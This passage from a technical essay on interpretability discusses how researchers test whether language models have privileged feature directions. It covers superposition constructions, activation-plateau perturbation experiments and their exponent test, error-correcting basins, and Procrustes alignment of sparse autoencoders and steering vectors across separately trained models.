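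Their main task is to detect every pair of features that are on together, such as "French and legal text". With 1,000 on-or-off features there are 499,500 pairs, and giving each pair its own neuron would need as many neurons. Instead, each neuron adds up a random selection of the features and applies the ReLU to the total minus 1. Suppose there are 10,000 neurons and each reads a random tenth of the features. About 100 neurons then read both "French" and "legal", and their average output indicates whether both are on:

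- If both are on and nothing else is, each of the 100 neurons computes 2 − 1 = 1, so the average is 1.
- If only "French" is on, each computes 1 − 1 = 0, so the average is 0.
- If "French" and "past tense" are on, about ten of the 100 neurons also read "past tense" and output 1, so the average is a false 0.1.

The false signal stays small as long as few features are on at once. Hänni and colleagues proved that a layer can detect all pairs of *m* sparse features with a number of neurons that grows roughly as *m*^(2/3), even if the incoming features are in superposition.

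Groups of neurons can also reduce the noise in single features. Suppose 10,000 neurons serve 100,000 features, each feature feeds 100 neurons chosen at random, and each neuron subtracts 0.5 before its ReLU. If "French" alone is on, at strength 1, its 100 neurons all output 0.5, and twice their average is 1. If "French" is off and ten other features are on, each of the ten shares about one neuron with "French", so the same calculation gives about 0.1 instead of 0. Small errors in the incoming strengths disappear if they leave a neuron's total below 0.5. Hänni and colleagues use layers of this general type to correct errors between computing steps. They proved that a deep network of width *d* can then imitate a sparse on-or-off circuit of width roughly *d*^1.5.

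In a layer like this, each *w*ᵢ is a sum of about 1,000 feature directions, and the function bends along those sums. Recovering the weights perfectly would give 10,000 directions, none of which is a feature direction. The feature directions are still special to the layer as a whole, because the group of neurons that reads "French" suppresses a weak "French" signal and passes a strong one. Finding the feature directions requires measuring how the whole layer responds, as perturbation experiments on language models try to do.

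These constructions show what a layer could do, using weights that come from a proof rather than from training. They also assume that features are either on or off, and the functions that language models compute are unlikely to all resemble on-or-off circuits.

### Whether all circuits read one dictionary

So far, each example has had one list of features. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, argues that different parts of a network may read different lists of features from the same activations. He claims that even if a weighted sum gives each feature's strength, the activation need not be the sum of the feature directions, each multiplied by its strength.

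His example is a model that represents 1,000 animals in a space of 50 dimensions, whose dimensions stand for attributes such as size and furriness. Some circuits (parts of the network that together do one job) look up facts about elephants by reading the elephant direction. Others apply rules such as "a furry animal in the room may bother people with allergies" by reading the furriness direction. Circuits that deal with houses or economies might also read the size direction.

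A two-dimensional example shows the difficulty. Let size be the direction (1, 0), furriness (0, 1) and bear (0.6, 0.8). When the model represents a bear, the activation is (0.6, 0.8). A circuit that reads the bear direction outputs 1, one that reads size outputs 0.6, and one that reads furriness outputs 0.8. Multiplying each direction by its reading and adding the results gives (1.2, 1.6), twice the actual activation.

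A sparse dictionary would describe the activation as bear at strength 1, with size and furriness at 0, although two circuits read size as 0.6 and furriness as 0.8. The attribute dictionary gives those two values but has no entry for bear. Using all three directions at half strength (0.5, 0.3 and 0.4) also rebuilds the activation, but then the bear circuit appears to get half its signal from the bear direction and half from the attributes. In the full example, a circuit that only needs to read the elephant direction would appear to be connected to all 50 attributes as well. Whichever dictionary a researcher picks, some circuits look far more complicated than they are.

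The main reply is that "elephant" isn't a separate feature if a model represents it entirely through its attributes. Such a model couldn't distinguish a small, pink, furry elephant from a rabbit with the same attributes. On this view, the attributes are the basic units, and "elephant" is a combination that often occurs, like the "red triangle" entry that a sparse autoencoder may learn when it should have learned "red" and "triangle". One critic argued that if further training taught the model the Scrabble value of each animal's name, new circuits might read "elephant" as a combination that includes the score, while the old circuits read it without the score. A tool that labelled both directions "elephant" would hide this difference.

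Bushnaq answered that calling the attributes basic doesn't remove the circuits that read particular combinations of them. Describing an elephant circuit through 50 attributes obscures it for the same reason that describing it through neurons does. The model can also represent a tiny elephant by adding the directions for "tiny" and "elephant", with interference of about 1/√50, or 0.14, between them. As for the Scrabble case, further training can shift a feature's direction slightly in any model. He also offered a 100-dimensional version in which half of each animal's vector encodes attributes and the other half is a random label.

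That version seems to help the critics more than Bushnaq. With separate labels, a dictionary of 1,000 labels and 50 attributes can rebuild every activation with the right strengths if the circuits for animal facts read only the label. If they read the whole animal vector, the difficulty returns. Inspecting the weights of real circuits could show which they read, but Bushnaq's case is a thought experiment, and he presents its relevance to language models as a guess.

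The argument depends on the circuits reading those 1,050 directions and not others, so it doesn't support claim B, even though two dictionaries rebuild the same activations perfectly. A third dictionary, obtained by rotating the animals and leaving the activations in place, would match no circuit. The example therefore has a privileged set of directions but no single sparse code that gives the strength of each one.

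Bushnaq suggests reversing the usual order of work. Researchers would first split the weights into simple circuits, then take the directions those circuits read and write as features. In the bear example, this would find all three directions. It would also find *p* + *q* and *p* − *q* in the multiplication network, but a researcher would still have to decide what those two directions mean.

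## Perturbing a language model along candidate feature directions

When groups of neurons read a feature together, no single weight vector shows its direction. A researcher can still look for it by perturbing the activation and measuring how the rest of the network responds. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, did this with pairs of prompts that differ only in their last word, such as "The house was big" and "The house was in". Early in GPT-2 Large, they replaced the last word's activation with a series of blends of the two prompts' last-word activations. For some pairs, the output changed steadily along the series. For others, it hardly changed at first, switched abruptly from one prompt's output to the other's, then hardly changed again. Researchers call the flat stretches activation plateaus.

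Plateaus were flatter when more layers lay between the blended activation and the measurement. Holding the MLP outputs constant across the series removed the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs constant made little difference. The plateaus also appeared in a version of the model without LayerNorm. At the abrupt switch, more neurons turned on or off per unit of distance than elsewhere. The plateaus therefore seem to come from the folds of many neurons, accumulated over many layers.

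A network built from the noise-suppressing layers that Hänni and colleagues constructed should react more strongly to a push along a feature direction than to an equal push along a mixture of two such directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested this prediction on language models in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*.

### Measuring when a plateau breaks

Their main experiments used Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google. They took the activation *a* of the last token after layer 2, turned it by an angle α toward a chosen direction, and let the model finish its computation. The perturbed activation is

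*a*(α) = cos α · *a* + sin α · |*a*| · *d*,

where *d* has length one and is perpendicular to *a*. This keeps the activation's length the same. For example, turning (10, 0, 0) by 30 degrees toward (0, 1, 0) gives (8.66, 5, 0), which still has length 10. The sideways shift is 5.

The response is the distance between the perturbed and unperturbed residual streams at the second-to-last layer. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the median response over 30 short pieces of web text. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest angle at which this median exceeds a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the smaller of the two directions' maximum responses, so that both would reach it. They first tried one threshold for all directions, but the most responsive directions crossed it at very small angles and the least responsive never did.

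The candidate feature directions came from three methods:

- **Contrastive directions** are average differences between the activations of matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". There were 33 of them: 14 for concepts such as gender, wealth and tense, ten for natural languages and nine for programming languages.
- **MELBO directions** come from a search by Mack and Turner for the directions that change later activations most. The search needs no labels.
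- **SAE directions** are decoder vectors from a sparse autoencoder trained on layer 2. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used the 33 that were most active on web text.

The controls were random directions, the principal components of the activations, and averages of 30 differences between randomly paired activations. The last control was the strictest, because its directions are built like the contrastive ones but the pairs have no concept in common.

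To test mixtures, the experimenters made each pair of directions perpendicular to *a* and to each other, then varied φ from 0 to 90 degrees in cos φ · *d*₁ + sin φ · *d*₂. Making two strongly overlapping directions perpendicular would distort them, so they used only pairs with a cosine below 0.1 in absolute value, which left 318 of the 528 possible contrastive pairs.

The angles seem to correspond to changes in behaviour. When steering Qwen3 from English to Mandarin, Ferreira da Silva found that the output and the response started to change at about the same perturbation size. The share of Mandarin tokens in the output peaked at about 80% near 20 degrees, close to the peak of the response.

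### The exponent p

Suppose the plateau breaks at angle α₁ along *d*₁, at α₂ along *d*₂, and at α along a mixture. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted the number *p* in

(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)^*p* + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)^*p* = 1.

Each term divides the shift along one direction by the shift that breaks the plateau along that direction alone. As a result, *p* depends only on how mixtures compare with the pure directions, not on which direction is more sensitive.

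In the example with an activation of length 10, suppose the plateau breaks at 30 degrees along each direction, so a sideways shift of 5 is enough to break it. An equal mixture of the two directions has φ = 45 degrees and divides its shift evenly between them.

| Exponent | Angle at which the equal mixture breaks the plateau | Total sideways shift | Shift along each direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 2 | 30° | 5.00 | 3.54 |
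| *p* = 2.4 | 32° | 5.30 | 3.75 |
| *p* → ∞ | 45° | 7.07 | 5.00 |

With *p* = 2, only the total size of the shift matters, so the mixture needs the same size of shift as either pure direction. In the limit of large *p*, each direction has its own threshold, and nothing happens until the shift along one of them reaches 5. The mixture then needs a total shift 41% larger than a pure direction does. With *p* = 2.4, it needs one 6% larger.

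For the wealth and gender directions, the fitted *p* was 2.40, and the measured points lay on average 1.2% from the curve. Steering along both directions at once also had a sensible effect on the output. Given the prompt "The other day I met someone who", the model wrote about a homeless woman.

### Why p = 2 can't favour features over mixtures

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim model the response to a shift *v* as some function of Σᵢ *w*ᵢ|*f*ᵢ·*v*|^*p*, where the *f*ᵢ are the privileged directions and the weights *w*ᵢ are their sensitivities. For *p* = 2, this sum is the quadratic form *v*ᵀ*Av*, with *A* = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*f*ᵢ*f*ᵢᵀ. If *v* has dimension *d*, *A* has at most *d* nonzero eigenvalues no matter how many directions go into the sum, so it can't single out more than *d* directions.

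Under a quadratic form, two perpendicular directions can't both score higher than all their mixtures. For example, under 4*v*₁² + *v*₂², the first axis scores 4 and the second scores 1, but an equal mixture scores 2.5, which is higher than the second axis. In general, the scores of *d*₁ and *d*₂ have the same sum as the scores of their two equal mixtures, (*d*₁ + *d*₂)/√2 and (*d*₁ − *d*₂)/√2, so the mixtures can't both score lower than both pure directions.

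In a linear network with matrix *J*, a perturbation *v* changes the output by *Jv*, and the squared length of that change is always a quadratic form, *v*ᵀ*J*ᵀ*Jv*. Any smooth network behaves this way for tiny perturbations, so the test needs perturbations large enough to move the activation off the plateau.

An exponent above 2 is necessary but not always sufficient. For the regular pentagon of unit vectors, the sum of the squares (*w*ᵢ·*v*)² is 2.5 in every direction, as the tight-frame formula implies, but the sum of the fourth powers is also constant, at 1.875. Five features in a plane are too crowded for *p* = 4 to distinguish them from mixtures. If the features are nearly perpendicular, *p* = 4 does separate them, because an equal mixture of two features scores about half as much as either feature alone.

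The fit assumes that all other features contribute negligibly to the response, which may be false when there are many of them. With 10,000 equally weighted random directions in 1,000 dimensions and *p* = 2.4, the others together contribute about three times as much to the sum as the feature under test. They contribute about equally to pure directions and mixtures, which pulls the fitted exponent toward 2. Under these assumptions, a true exponent of about 2.9 would give a fitted exponent of 2.4.

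### Rotating the model, and rotating only the candidates

If a global rotation *R* turns the activations, the weights and the candidate directions together, the perturbed activation becomes *Ra*(α) and the later streams rotate too. The distance between the perturbed and unperturbed streams stays the same, so the plateau-breaking angles and the exponent *p* do not change. The exponent can therefore single out some directions without favoring the stored coordinates.

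Rotating the candidate directions without rotating the model does change the exponent. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took 40 contrastive pairs and tilted each pair's direction by increasing angles toward a random direction perpendicular to it, repeating this four times per pair. The median exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 with the original directions to about 2.0 at 90 degrees. If all directions in the stream were equally good candidates, tilting them would not lower the exponent.

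### Results for candidates and controls

The last column below converts each mean exponent into the extra shift that an equal mixture would need.

| Directions in Gemma-2-9B | Mean *p* | 95% interval for the mean | Median *p* | Extra shift for an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 | 6% |
| SAE | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 | 4% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 | 3% |
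| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 | 0.8% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 | 0.5% |

The contrastive result also held in Yi-1.5-9B, Mistral-7B-v0.3, Aya-Expanse-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B. It held for perturbations at layers 5, 10 and 20, for measurements at earlier layers, for measurements of the change in the predicted probabilities instead of the stream, for half or double the threshold, and for starting text in Chinese or computer code. Across all these variations, the mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63. The SAE result comes from Gemma-2-9B alone.

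To check that the method finds features when they exist, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim applied it to a small network with known features. The network removes noise from inputs in which two features are on, and has 1,024 neurons for 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 features. Its weights are random, apart from two scaling factors chosen to minimise the error. Its activation function, tanh³, nearly erases small values, turning 0.1 into about 0.001. Along the true feature directions, *p* was between 3 and 3.4, and was highest in the network with the most features. It fell toward 2 as the directions turned away from the true ones. At a cosine of 0.8 with the true directions, it was 2.3 to 2.6, about the same as for contrastive directions in language models. The researchers conclude that their candidate directions may only approximate real features, which would have higher exponents.

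The toy network supports the method, but unlike the residual stream, its inputs have one coordinate per feature. The experimenters therefore perturb a space in which the features are perpendicular axes, and features outnumber dimensions only in the neurons. The test doesn't yet show whether the method can recover known features from a space with more features than dimensions.

### How strong the evidence is

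An equal mixture of contrastive directions needs only about 6% more shift than a pure direction, compared with 41% if the thresholds were independent. The interval for MELBO directions starts at 2.01 and overlaps those of all three controls. MELBO also searches for directions with a large response, so a somewhat smaller response between two of them would not be surprising. The contrastive result is the strongest because its interval is well separated from those of the controls, and the random-difference control makes it unlikely that an arbitrary average of activation differences would do as well.

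The sweeps cover mixtures that add the two directions but not mixtures that subtract one from the other, so a quadratic response could look like one with a larger exponent. If the later changes caused by *d*₁ and *d*₂ had a cosine of −0.11, they would partly cancel in the sum, and an equal mixture would need 6% more shift, just as with *p* = 2.4. Over the whole sweep, the two curves would differ by only about 1%, roughly the typical error of the fits. In the difference *d*₁ − *d*₂, the changes would reinforce each other, and the plateau would end at a shift about 5% smaller than along a pure direction. If the signs of the directions are arbitrary, these effects should average out over many pairs, as they seem to for the controls. But the signs of contrastive directions follow a convention, since every language direction runs from English to the other language. Repeating the sweep with one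 direction reversed would test this explanation.

Finding *p* above 2 for all the contrastive pairs doesn't establish superposition. The stream in Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 dimensions, so 33 privileged directions could all be perpendicular to one another. A network with a separate threshold along each of 3,584 perpendicular directions would also pass the test. The result is evidence against the claim that no direction differs from its mixtures, but it doesn't show how many privileged directions there are.

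### Plateaus without feature directions

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim discuss other explanations of plateaus. Networks may have learned to be robust around the activations that occur in practice, whether or not they correct errors in particular features. Or real activations may lie on a curved, lower-dimensional surface, and the later layers may pull nearby points back onto it. In that case, a direction could be special near one activation but not another.

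Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, found regions that fit this picture. They moved activations around circles centred on the origin and measured how much several layers stretched or compressed each part of the circle. Activations from real text were surrounded by regions of low stretching, which they call basins, and a barrier of strong stretching separated the basins of two activations. Synthetic activations with the same mean and covariance as the real ones usually shared one basin. The height of the barrier distinguished real pairs from synthetic ones almost perfectly in some models, with scores of 0.938 to 0.996 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

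Some of these basins lie along feature directions. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, Finlayson and colleagues found a compliance basin and a refusal basin along the contrastive refusal direction. When they moved only the first token of the reply to "Why is the sky blue?" into the refusal basin, the model refused to answer. English, Chinese and Greek text also occupied separate basins.

They then used the basins to choose how far to push English activations toward Chinese. On web text, a fixed push chosen on Wikipedia made 74.8% of the next tokens Chinese and left 8.2% in other scripts. Pushing each activation to the bottom of the neighbouring basin changed these shares to 77.9% and 6.6%. This modest gain shows that the basins affect what the model writes.

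Basins could also explain an exponent above 2. The direction from English to French leads toward activations that occur in real text, while a mixture of the "French" and "Python" directions may lead toward activations that rarely do. The barrier could then be farther away along the mixture, even if the network has no fixed list of feature directions. The exponent stays above 2 for starting points in English, Chinese and code, which is some evidence that the directions themselves matter, though a direction could still lead to a different basin from each starting point.

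### Searching for directions with a high exponent

In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions that maximise *p*, a method that would find features without labels if *p* marked them reliably. They found directions with high exponents that did not otherwise behave like features. They tentatively conclude that an exponent above 2 is necessary but not sufficient for a direction to be a feature.

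*In search of natural features*, a set of preliminary experiments on GPT-2, found a similar problem with a different score. The score compares how much an MLP layer amplifies a direction when the activation's component along it is large with how much it amplifies it when the component is small. A linear layer scores zero. SAE directions scored higher than activations from text, which scored higher than random directions, but SAE directions were not even approximately local maxima. Searches for maxima in GPT-2 small, started from more than 100,000 different activations, all ended at one of the same four directions, associated with "the", whitespace, continuations of words, and abstract nouns. More complicated versions of the score had more maxima. The directions of greatest variance may explain part of the pattern, and the paper describes this as the most likely way for the results to turn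 out uninteresting.

The same experiments included a rough attempt to repeat the perturbation test on GPT-2 XL, using pairs of directions that maximised or minimised the score. The plateau region was far from circular, but parts of its boundary curved inward, whereas a curve with *p* above 2 bulges outward everywhere. The result is evidence of a nonlinear response but does not replicate the published one.

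A later test of the J-lens by Francisco Ferreira da Silva, the paper's first author, produced a conflict that is harder to dismiss. Anthropic introduced the J-lens in 2026 to find the words that an activation makes a model ready to express. According to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, the method gives each token a direction at each layer, using the average first-order effect of that layer on a later one. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* replicated the core claims about the J-lens on Qwen3.6-27B and found the evidence compelling. *Francisco Ferreira da Silva's Shortform* then reported an exponent test on J-lens directions in that model, using 100 pairs of Chinese words at layer 36 of 64. The test classed the J-lens directions as non-features, while contrastive directions in the same model still had exponents above 2. Ferreira da Silva became less confident in both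 the J-lens and the exponent test.

The two methods may be measuring different things. A J-lens direction is designed to read an activation, like a probe vector, while the exponent test pushes the activation along that direction. As with the "cat" and "happy" vectors, the direction that reads a concept best isn't necessarily the one that represents it. Running the test on the representation vectors for the same words would help show whether the J-lens directions fail because the words aren't features or because the test used the wrong vectors.

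## Comparing two models trained separately

Every test of feature directions so far has used a single model. Another test is to train a second model from different random starting weights and look for the same directions in it. If they reappear, they probably come from the data or the training process rather than from an accident of one run. If they don't, claim B does not follow, because two networks can multiply *p* and *q* by reading different sums and differences, and each still reads definite directions.

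The axes of two separately trained models have no reason to match, so a comparison has to allow for a rotation. The models compute similar but not identical functions, so in general no rotation turns one exactly into the other. Researchers have to estimate the best rotation from data and then measure how well it aligns the two models.

### Fitting the rotation

The standard method is orthogonal Procrustes alignment. Run both models on the same texts, and let *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ be their activations for text *i*, after subtracting each model's average. The method finds the rotation or reflection *R* that minimises

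Σᵢ |*Ra*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|².

Since *R* preserves lengths, minimising this sum means making Σᵢ *b*ᵢ·*Ra*ᵢ as large as possible. The solution is

*R* = *UV*ᵀ, where *U*Σ*V*ᵀ is the singular value decomposition of Σᵢ *b*ᵢ*a*ᵢᵀ.

The decomposition splits a matrix into a rotation, a stretch and another rotation (or reflections), and the formula discards the stretch.

Suppose four texts have activations *a*ᵢ of (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) in one model, and *b*ᵢ of (0, 3), (0, −3), (−1, 0) and (1, 0) in the other. The matrix Σᵢ *b*ᵢ*a*ᵢᵀ has rows (0, −2) and (12, 0). Its singular values are 12 and 2, and replacing both with 1 gives the rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), a counterclockwise rotation of 90 degrees. This rotation maps the last two activations exactly but sends (2, 0) to (0, 2) instead of (0, 3). A general linear map could also stretch the first model's first axis by 1.5 and fit all four.

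| Map | Adjustable numbers in 512 dimensions | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering of coordinates | none, only a choice of order | each coordinate's values |
| Rotation or reflection | 130,816 | lengths and angles |
| Any linear map | 262,144 | sums and proportions, but not angles |

A good fit is weaker evidence that two models are similar when the map between them is more flexible. With 512 texts or fewer, a linear map can usually match any two 512-dimensional models perfectly on those texts, whatever the models have learned. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) uses only orthogonal maps, partly because a general linear map can reshape the covariance of the data.

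A comparison can also allow for a rotation without fitting one. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, describe each activation by its cosine similarities to the activations of a fixed set of anchor examples. With anchors at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the activation (3, 1) becomes (0.95, 0.32). Rotating the activation and the anchors together by 90 degrees leaves both cosines unchanged. Reflection and uniform rescaling don't change them either, but adding a constant vector to everything does.

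They tested this on about 20,000 words shared by two sets of English word embeddings, FastText and Word2Vec, using 300 anchors. The average cosine between a word's two vectors was 0.01 in the original coordinates and 0.86 in the anchor description. Lists of cosines might look alike even for unrelated words, so the better evidence is that a word's closest match in the other set was usually the word itself. This shows that the two sets arrange words similarly, but it doesn't identify feature directions, because the anchors are examples that the researchers chose.

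### Moving a dictionary between seeds

*Polymorphism Is Rotation*, a May 2026 preprint by the independent researcher Jordan McCann, applies Procrustes alignment to SAEs. Some of its experiments used a two-layer transformer with 104,448 parameters and a 64-dimensional stream. The model takes sequences of three kinds of brackets and outputs each token's type, the nesting depth, and whether the sequence is still valid. Five seeds shared frozen input and output weights, and five others shared no weights. The other experiments used nine public training runs of Pythia-70m, a language model with a 512-dimensional stream.

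McCann trained an SAE on one seed and applied it to the activations of another. The score is explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activation.

| Models | Without rotation | After one fitted rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket model, shared input and output weights | below 0 at every internal site | 0.976 to 0.990 |
| Bracket model, independent seeds | −1.53 to −0.58 | 0.965 to 0.987 |
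| Pythia-70m | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |

In the bracket models with shared weights, the rotation brought the score to within 0.025 of the SAE's score on its own seed. The results for Pythia were more uneven, and the 0.025 figure doesn't apply to them.

The negative scores are good evidence that a dictionary from one seed is useless on another without conversion. The high scores after rotation are weaker evidence that the two models share feature directions. On the bracket model, McCann also gave the SAE Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations, and the SAE scored 0.94 to 0.98 even though such noise contains no sparse features. The score also measures how well the SAE reconstructs the rotated activations, not how closely they match the other model's activations for the same tokens. A rotation that only aligned the two covariances might therefore score almost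 as well.

A stricter measure is whether each dictionary entry responds to the same tokens in both models. In Pythia, the average correlation between an entry's strengths in the two models was at most 0.075 before rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after. Depending on the layer, 15% to 51% of entries reached a correlation above 0.5. But this measure too would improve for arbitrary directions, because rotating one model's activations onto the other's makes any weighted sum of them agree better.

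Other work also finds that a rotation can match the main structure and miss much of the rest. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) aligned language models that had each learned a different language. A Procrustes rotation retrieved matching items at least as well as both a linear map with an added constant and a small neural network. Yet at layer 8 the rotation's error was 0.79 to 0.93 times the size of the target activations. If both sizes are measured around the mean, the rotation explains only about 14% to 38% of the variance. Retrieval hardly suffered because most of the error lay outside the directions in which the target varied most.

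The bracket models are not rotated copies of each other either. McCann searched over rotations, reorderings and rescalings of the weights and still found large differences between models trained from different seeds. The effects of removing each component from one model had a correlation of only 0.52 to 0.69 with the effects in another.

McCann also claims that the fitted rotations are uniformly random. For Pythia, the distance |*R* − *I*| averaged 31.99, while a random rotation in 512 dimensions gives about √(2 × 512) = 32. The eigenvalues looked like those of random rotations too. In *Features of SAEs are universal*, a post about the preprint, he asks readers to scrutinise this claim in particular.

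The eigenvalues of a fitted rotation can't establish that it has no structure. Moving each of the 512 coordinates one place along, with the last becoming the first, gives eigenvalues spread evenly around the unit circle and a distance from the identity of exactly 32, about what a random rotation would give. McCann separately ruled out a simple reordering, but other structured rotations would also pass the eigenvalue test. For instance, Adam tends to put outliers on coordinate axes, so a fitted rotation should send one seed's few outlier coordinates close to the other's, which would affect very few of the eigenvalues.

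### Decoder directions that match too well

McCann also trained a separate SAE on each seed and paired each decoder direction with its closest match in the other seed's dictionary, without any rotation. In Pythia's intermediate layers, at least 99% of directions had a match with a cosine above 0.5, and the average cosine between closest matches was 0.91 to 0.93. The average was 0.89 for the bracket model.

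This is very hard to reconcile with random rotations. If a feature lies along *w* in one model, it should lie along *Rw* in the other. The average cosine between a direction and its rotated version is the trace of *R* divided by *d*, which was 0.0006 for Pythia. Even the best match among 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.16.

McCann's explanation is that the decoders agree while the encoders read from a rotated frame. This restates the puzzle without resolving it, because a decoder writes in the same frame as the activations it has to rebuild. A decoder that follows their features therefore has to rotate with them.

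A possible answer comes from the pentagon example. After the activations were rotated by 36 degrees, the unchanged dictionary could still reconstruct every point, but it needed two directions instead of one. Similarly, two SAEs with nearly identical decoders could reconstruct the activations of two differently rotated models if each learned its own encoder. This could easily happen if both SAEs started from the same random weights and training barely changed their decoders. The cosine similarities between the decoders would then be high whatever the models had learned.

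The preprint does not report how the SAEs were initialised, so shared starting weights remain a guess. Two details are consistent with it: the Pythia SAEs had only 65,536 activations for both training and evaluation, and the bracket model's SAE reconstructed noise almost as well as real activations. Comparing the decoders after applying *R* to one of them would be a simple check. The cosines should be high only after the rotation if the SAEs found shared features, but the rotation should destroy the match if the decoders stayed near common starting values. The preprint reports only the unrotated comparison, so for now the matching decoders are not evidence of shared features.

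### Moving steering vectors

McCann built contrastive steering vectors in a model trained from one seed, then added them without rotation to models trained from other seeds. In the bracket models with shared input and output weights, the vector for nesting depth worked almost equally well in other seeds. A vector that suppressed the "invalid" signal needed about four times the dose. A third, meant to amplify the signal for closing brackets, had no effect in its own seed at a small dose but lowered accuracy in the other seeds by 0.183.

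In Pythia, vectors for sentiment, names and the size of numbers changed the predictions of models trained from other seeds 1.8 to 10 times as much as those of the model they came from. The measure records only how far the predictions moved, so it cannot show whether the effect was reversed, though McCann calls the transfer "inverted". A random rotation would make a vector roughly perpendicular to the intended direction, not opposite to it. The preprint recommends rotating the vectors before transferring them but does not test this, and the accompanying post lists it among its predictions.

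*Atlas-Alignment* (2025) translated steering vectors from one language model to another and found that Procrustes worked best among the translation methods it tested. Averaged over layers, the translated vectors scored 5.6 points lower than vectors made in the target model on a measure of how faithfully steering produced the intended concept.

Murphy and Brostow (2026) ran the largest test, in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*. For each of 56 pairings of models from different families, they fitted a rotation from one model's J-lens vectors to the other's on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. They steered the receiving model with the rotated vector and with its own vector, then compared the side effects. Steering toward "dog", for example, should also raise "puppy" more than "carburetor". In the middle layers, the side effects of the two vectors had a rank correlation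 of 0.78, compared with zero for a rotation fitted on shuffled words. The best linear map reached 0.85, and most of its advantage came from rescaling some axes.

Murphy and Brostow also fitted maps using only the output layers' word vectors. At a fifth to a third of the way through the network, even an unrestricted linear map fitted this way scored 0.44 to 0.48, compared with 0.85 to 0.86 for a rotation fitted at that depth. A rotation that aligns the output layers of two separately trained models does not necessarily align their earlier layers. This may explain why Oskin, who aligned two models by their output layers, found their intermediate concept directions about 90 degrees apart.

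It is less clear why two models should differ by roughly a rotation. Normalisation makes angles meaningful within each model, but it doesn't ensure that the angles match between models. Murphy and Brostow conjecture that models trained on the same world learn the same relations among concepts. But they found limited agreement when they moved vectors from language models into image classifiers trained without text. These vectors had 23% of the effect of the classifiers' own vectors, and two thirds of that effect was shared with related classes.

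Unlike SAE directions, J-lens vectors are labeled with words, so the researchers know in advance which direction in one model to compare with which in the other. J-lens vectors failed the exponent test in the previous section, so their transfer shows that the models respond similarly to certain pushes, but not that those pushes follow feature directions.

A more flexible map doesn't necessarily make SAE dictionaries easier to transfer. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) fitted linear maps between models of different sizes. A probe transferred from a 70-million-parameter model to a 160-million-parameter model worked about as well as one trained on the larger model, and vectors that change the response language transferred between Gemma 2 models. SAEs did not transfer without additional training. They are harder to transfer because the map must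 preserve thousands of directions and their thresholds together, whereas a probe depends on only one direction.

### Matching neurons one by one

In layers with a privileged basis, the natural way to compare two networks is to allow only reordering of their units. *Convergent Learning* (2015) examined whether such reordering could match the units of two networks trained from different starting points. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) paired the neurons of two image classifiers to make their activities agree as closely as possible. The agreement stayed nearly constant as they made the networks up to 32 times wider. For all but the narrowest networks, two trained networks matched less well than two random ones.

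A network depends on having suitable neuron axes, so they aren't arbitrary, even though different training runs find different ones. Brown and colleagues also took a trained image classifier with 92% accuracy, applied a random rotation just before a layer's nonlinearity, froze that layer, and retrained the later ones. The later layers could not undo the rotation. When the researchers repeated this on successive layers, the error rose about as much as if those layers had never been trained.

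*Soft Matching Distance* (2023) found more evidence of agreement. ResNet20 networks trained from different seeds matched better along their own axes than after a random rotation, and the match fell gradually as the rotation grew. The same held across architectures and training datasets. The two findings are compatible, because neurons can match better than rotated axes do and still be far from a one-to-one match. Two networks can also spread the same features over their neurons in different ways, so a poor match between neurons does not mean that the features differ.

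Brown and colleagues found a simple way to make the later neurons of two networks match much more closely, which is to copy the first network's first two blocks into the second, freeze them, and train the rest from scratch. This would make it easier to move tools between models. But because the frozen blocks already contain some of the first network's directions, finding those directions in the second network would no longer show that two independent runs had arrived at them.

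## When sparsity alone determines the dictionary

Within a single network, an SAE has to find the feature directions from the activations alone. Signal-processing researchers studied this problem, which they called dictionary learning, long before anyone trained an SAE on a language model. They proved that sparse data alone can determine a dictionary, up to the order and scale of its entries, if the data are varied enough.

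### Which changes of coordinates matter

Suppose every activation is exactly *x* = *Dz*, where the code *z* is sparse. Multiplying by any invertible matrix *M* gives *Mx* = (*MD*)*z*, so the new activations have the same codes, with *MD* as the dictionary. This holds for stretches as well as rotations. If reconstruction is exact and sparsity is the only criterion, a researcher can still find the codes from the stretched activations alone.

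Codes can be recovered even after a change that loses information. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, describe an experiment in which a random matrix compressed 16-by-16-pixel patches of natural photographs to half as many numbers. The dictionary learned from the compressed patches looked random, but correlating its codes with the original patches recovered the striped patterns that dictionary learning finds in uncompressed photographs.

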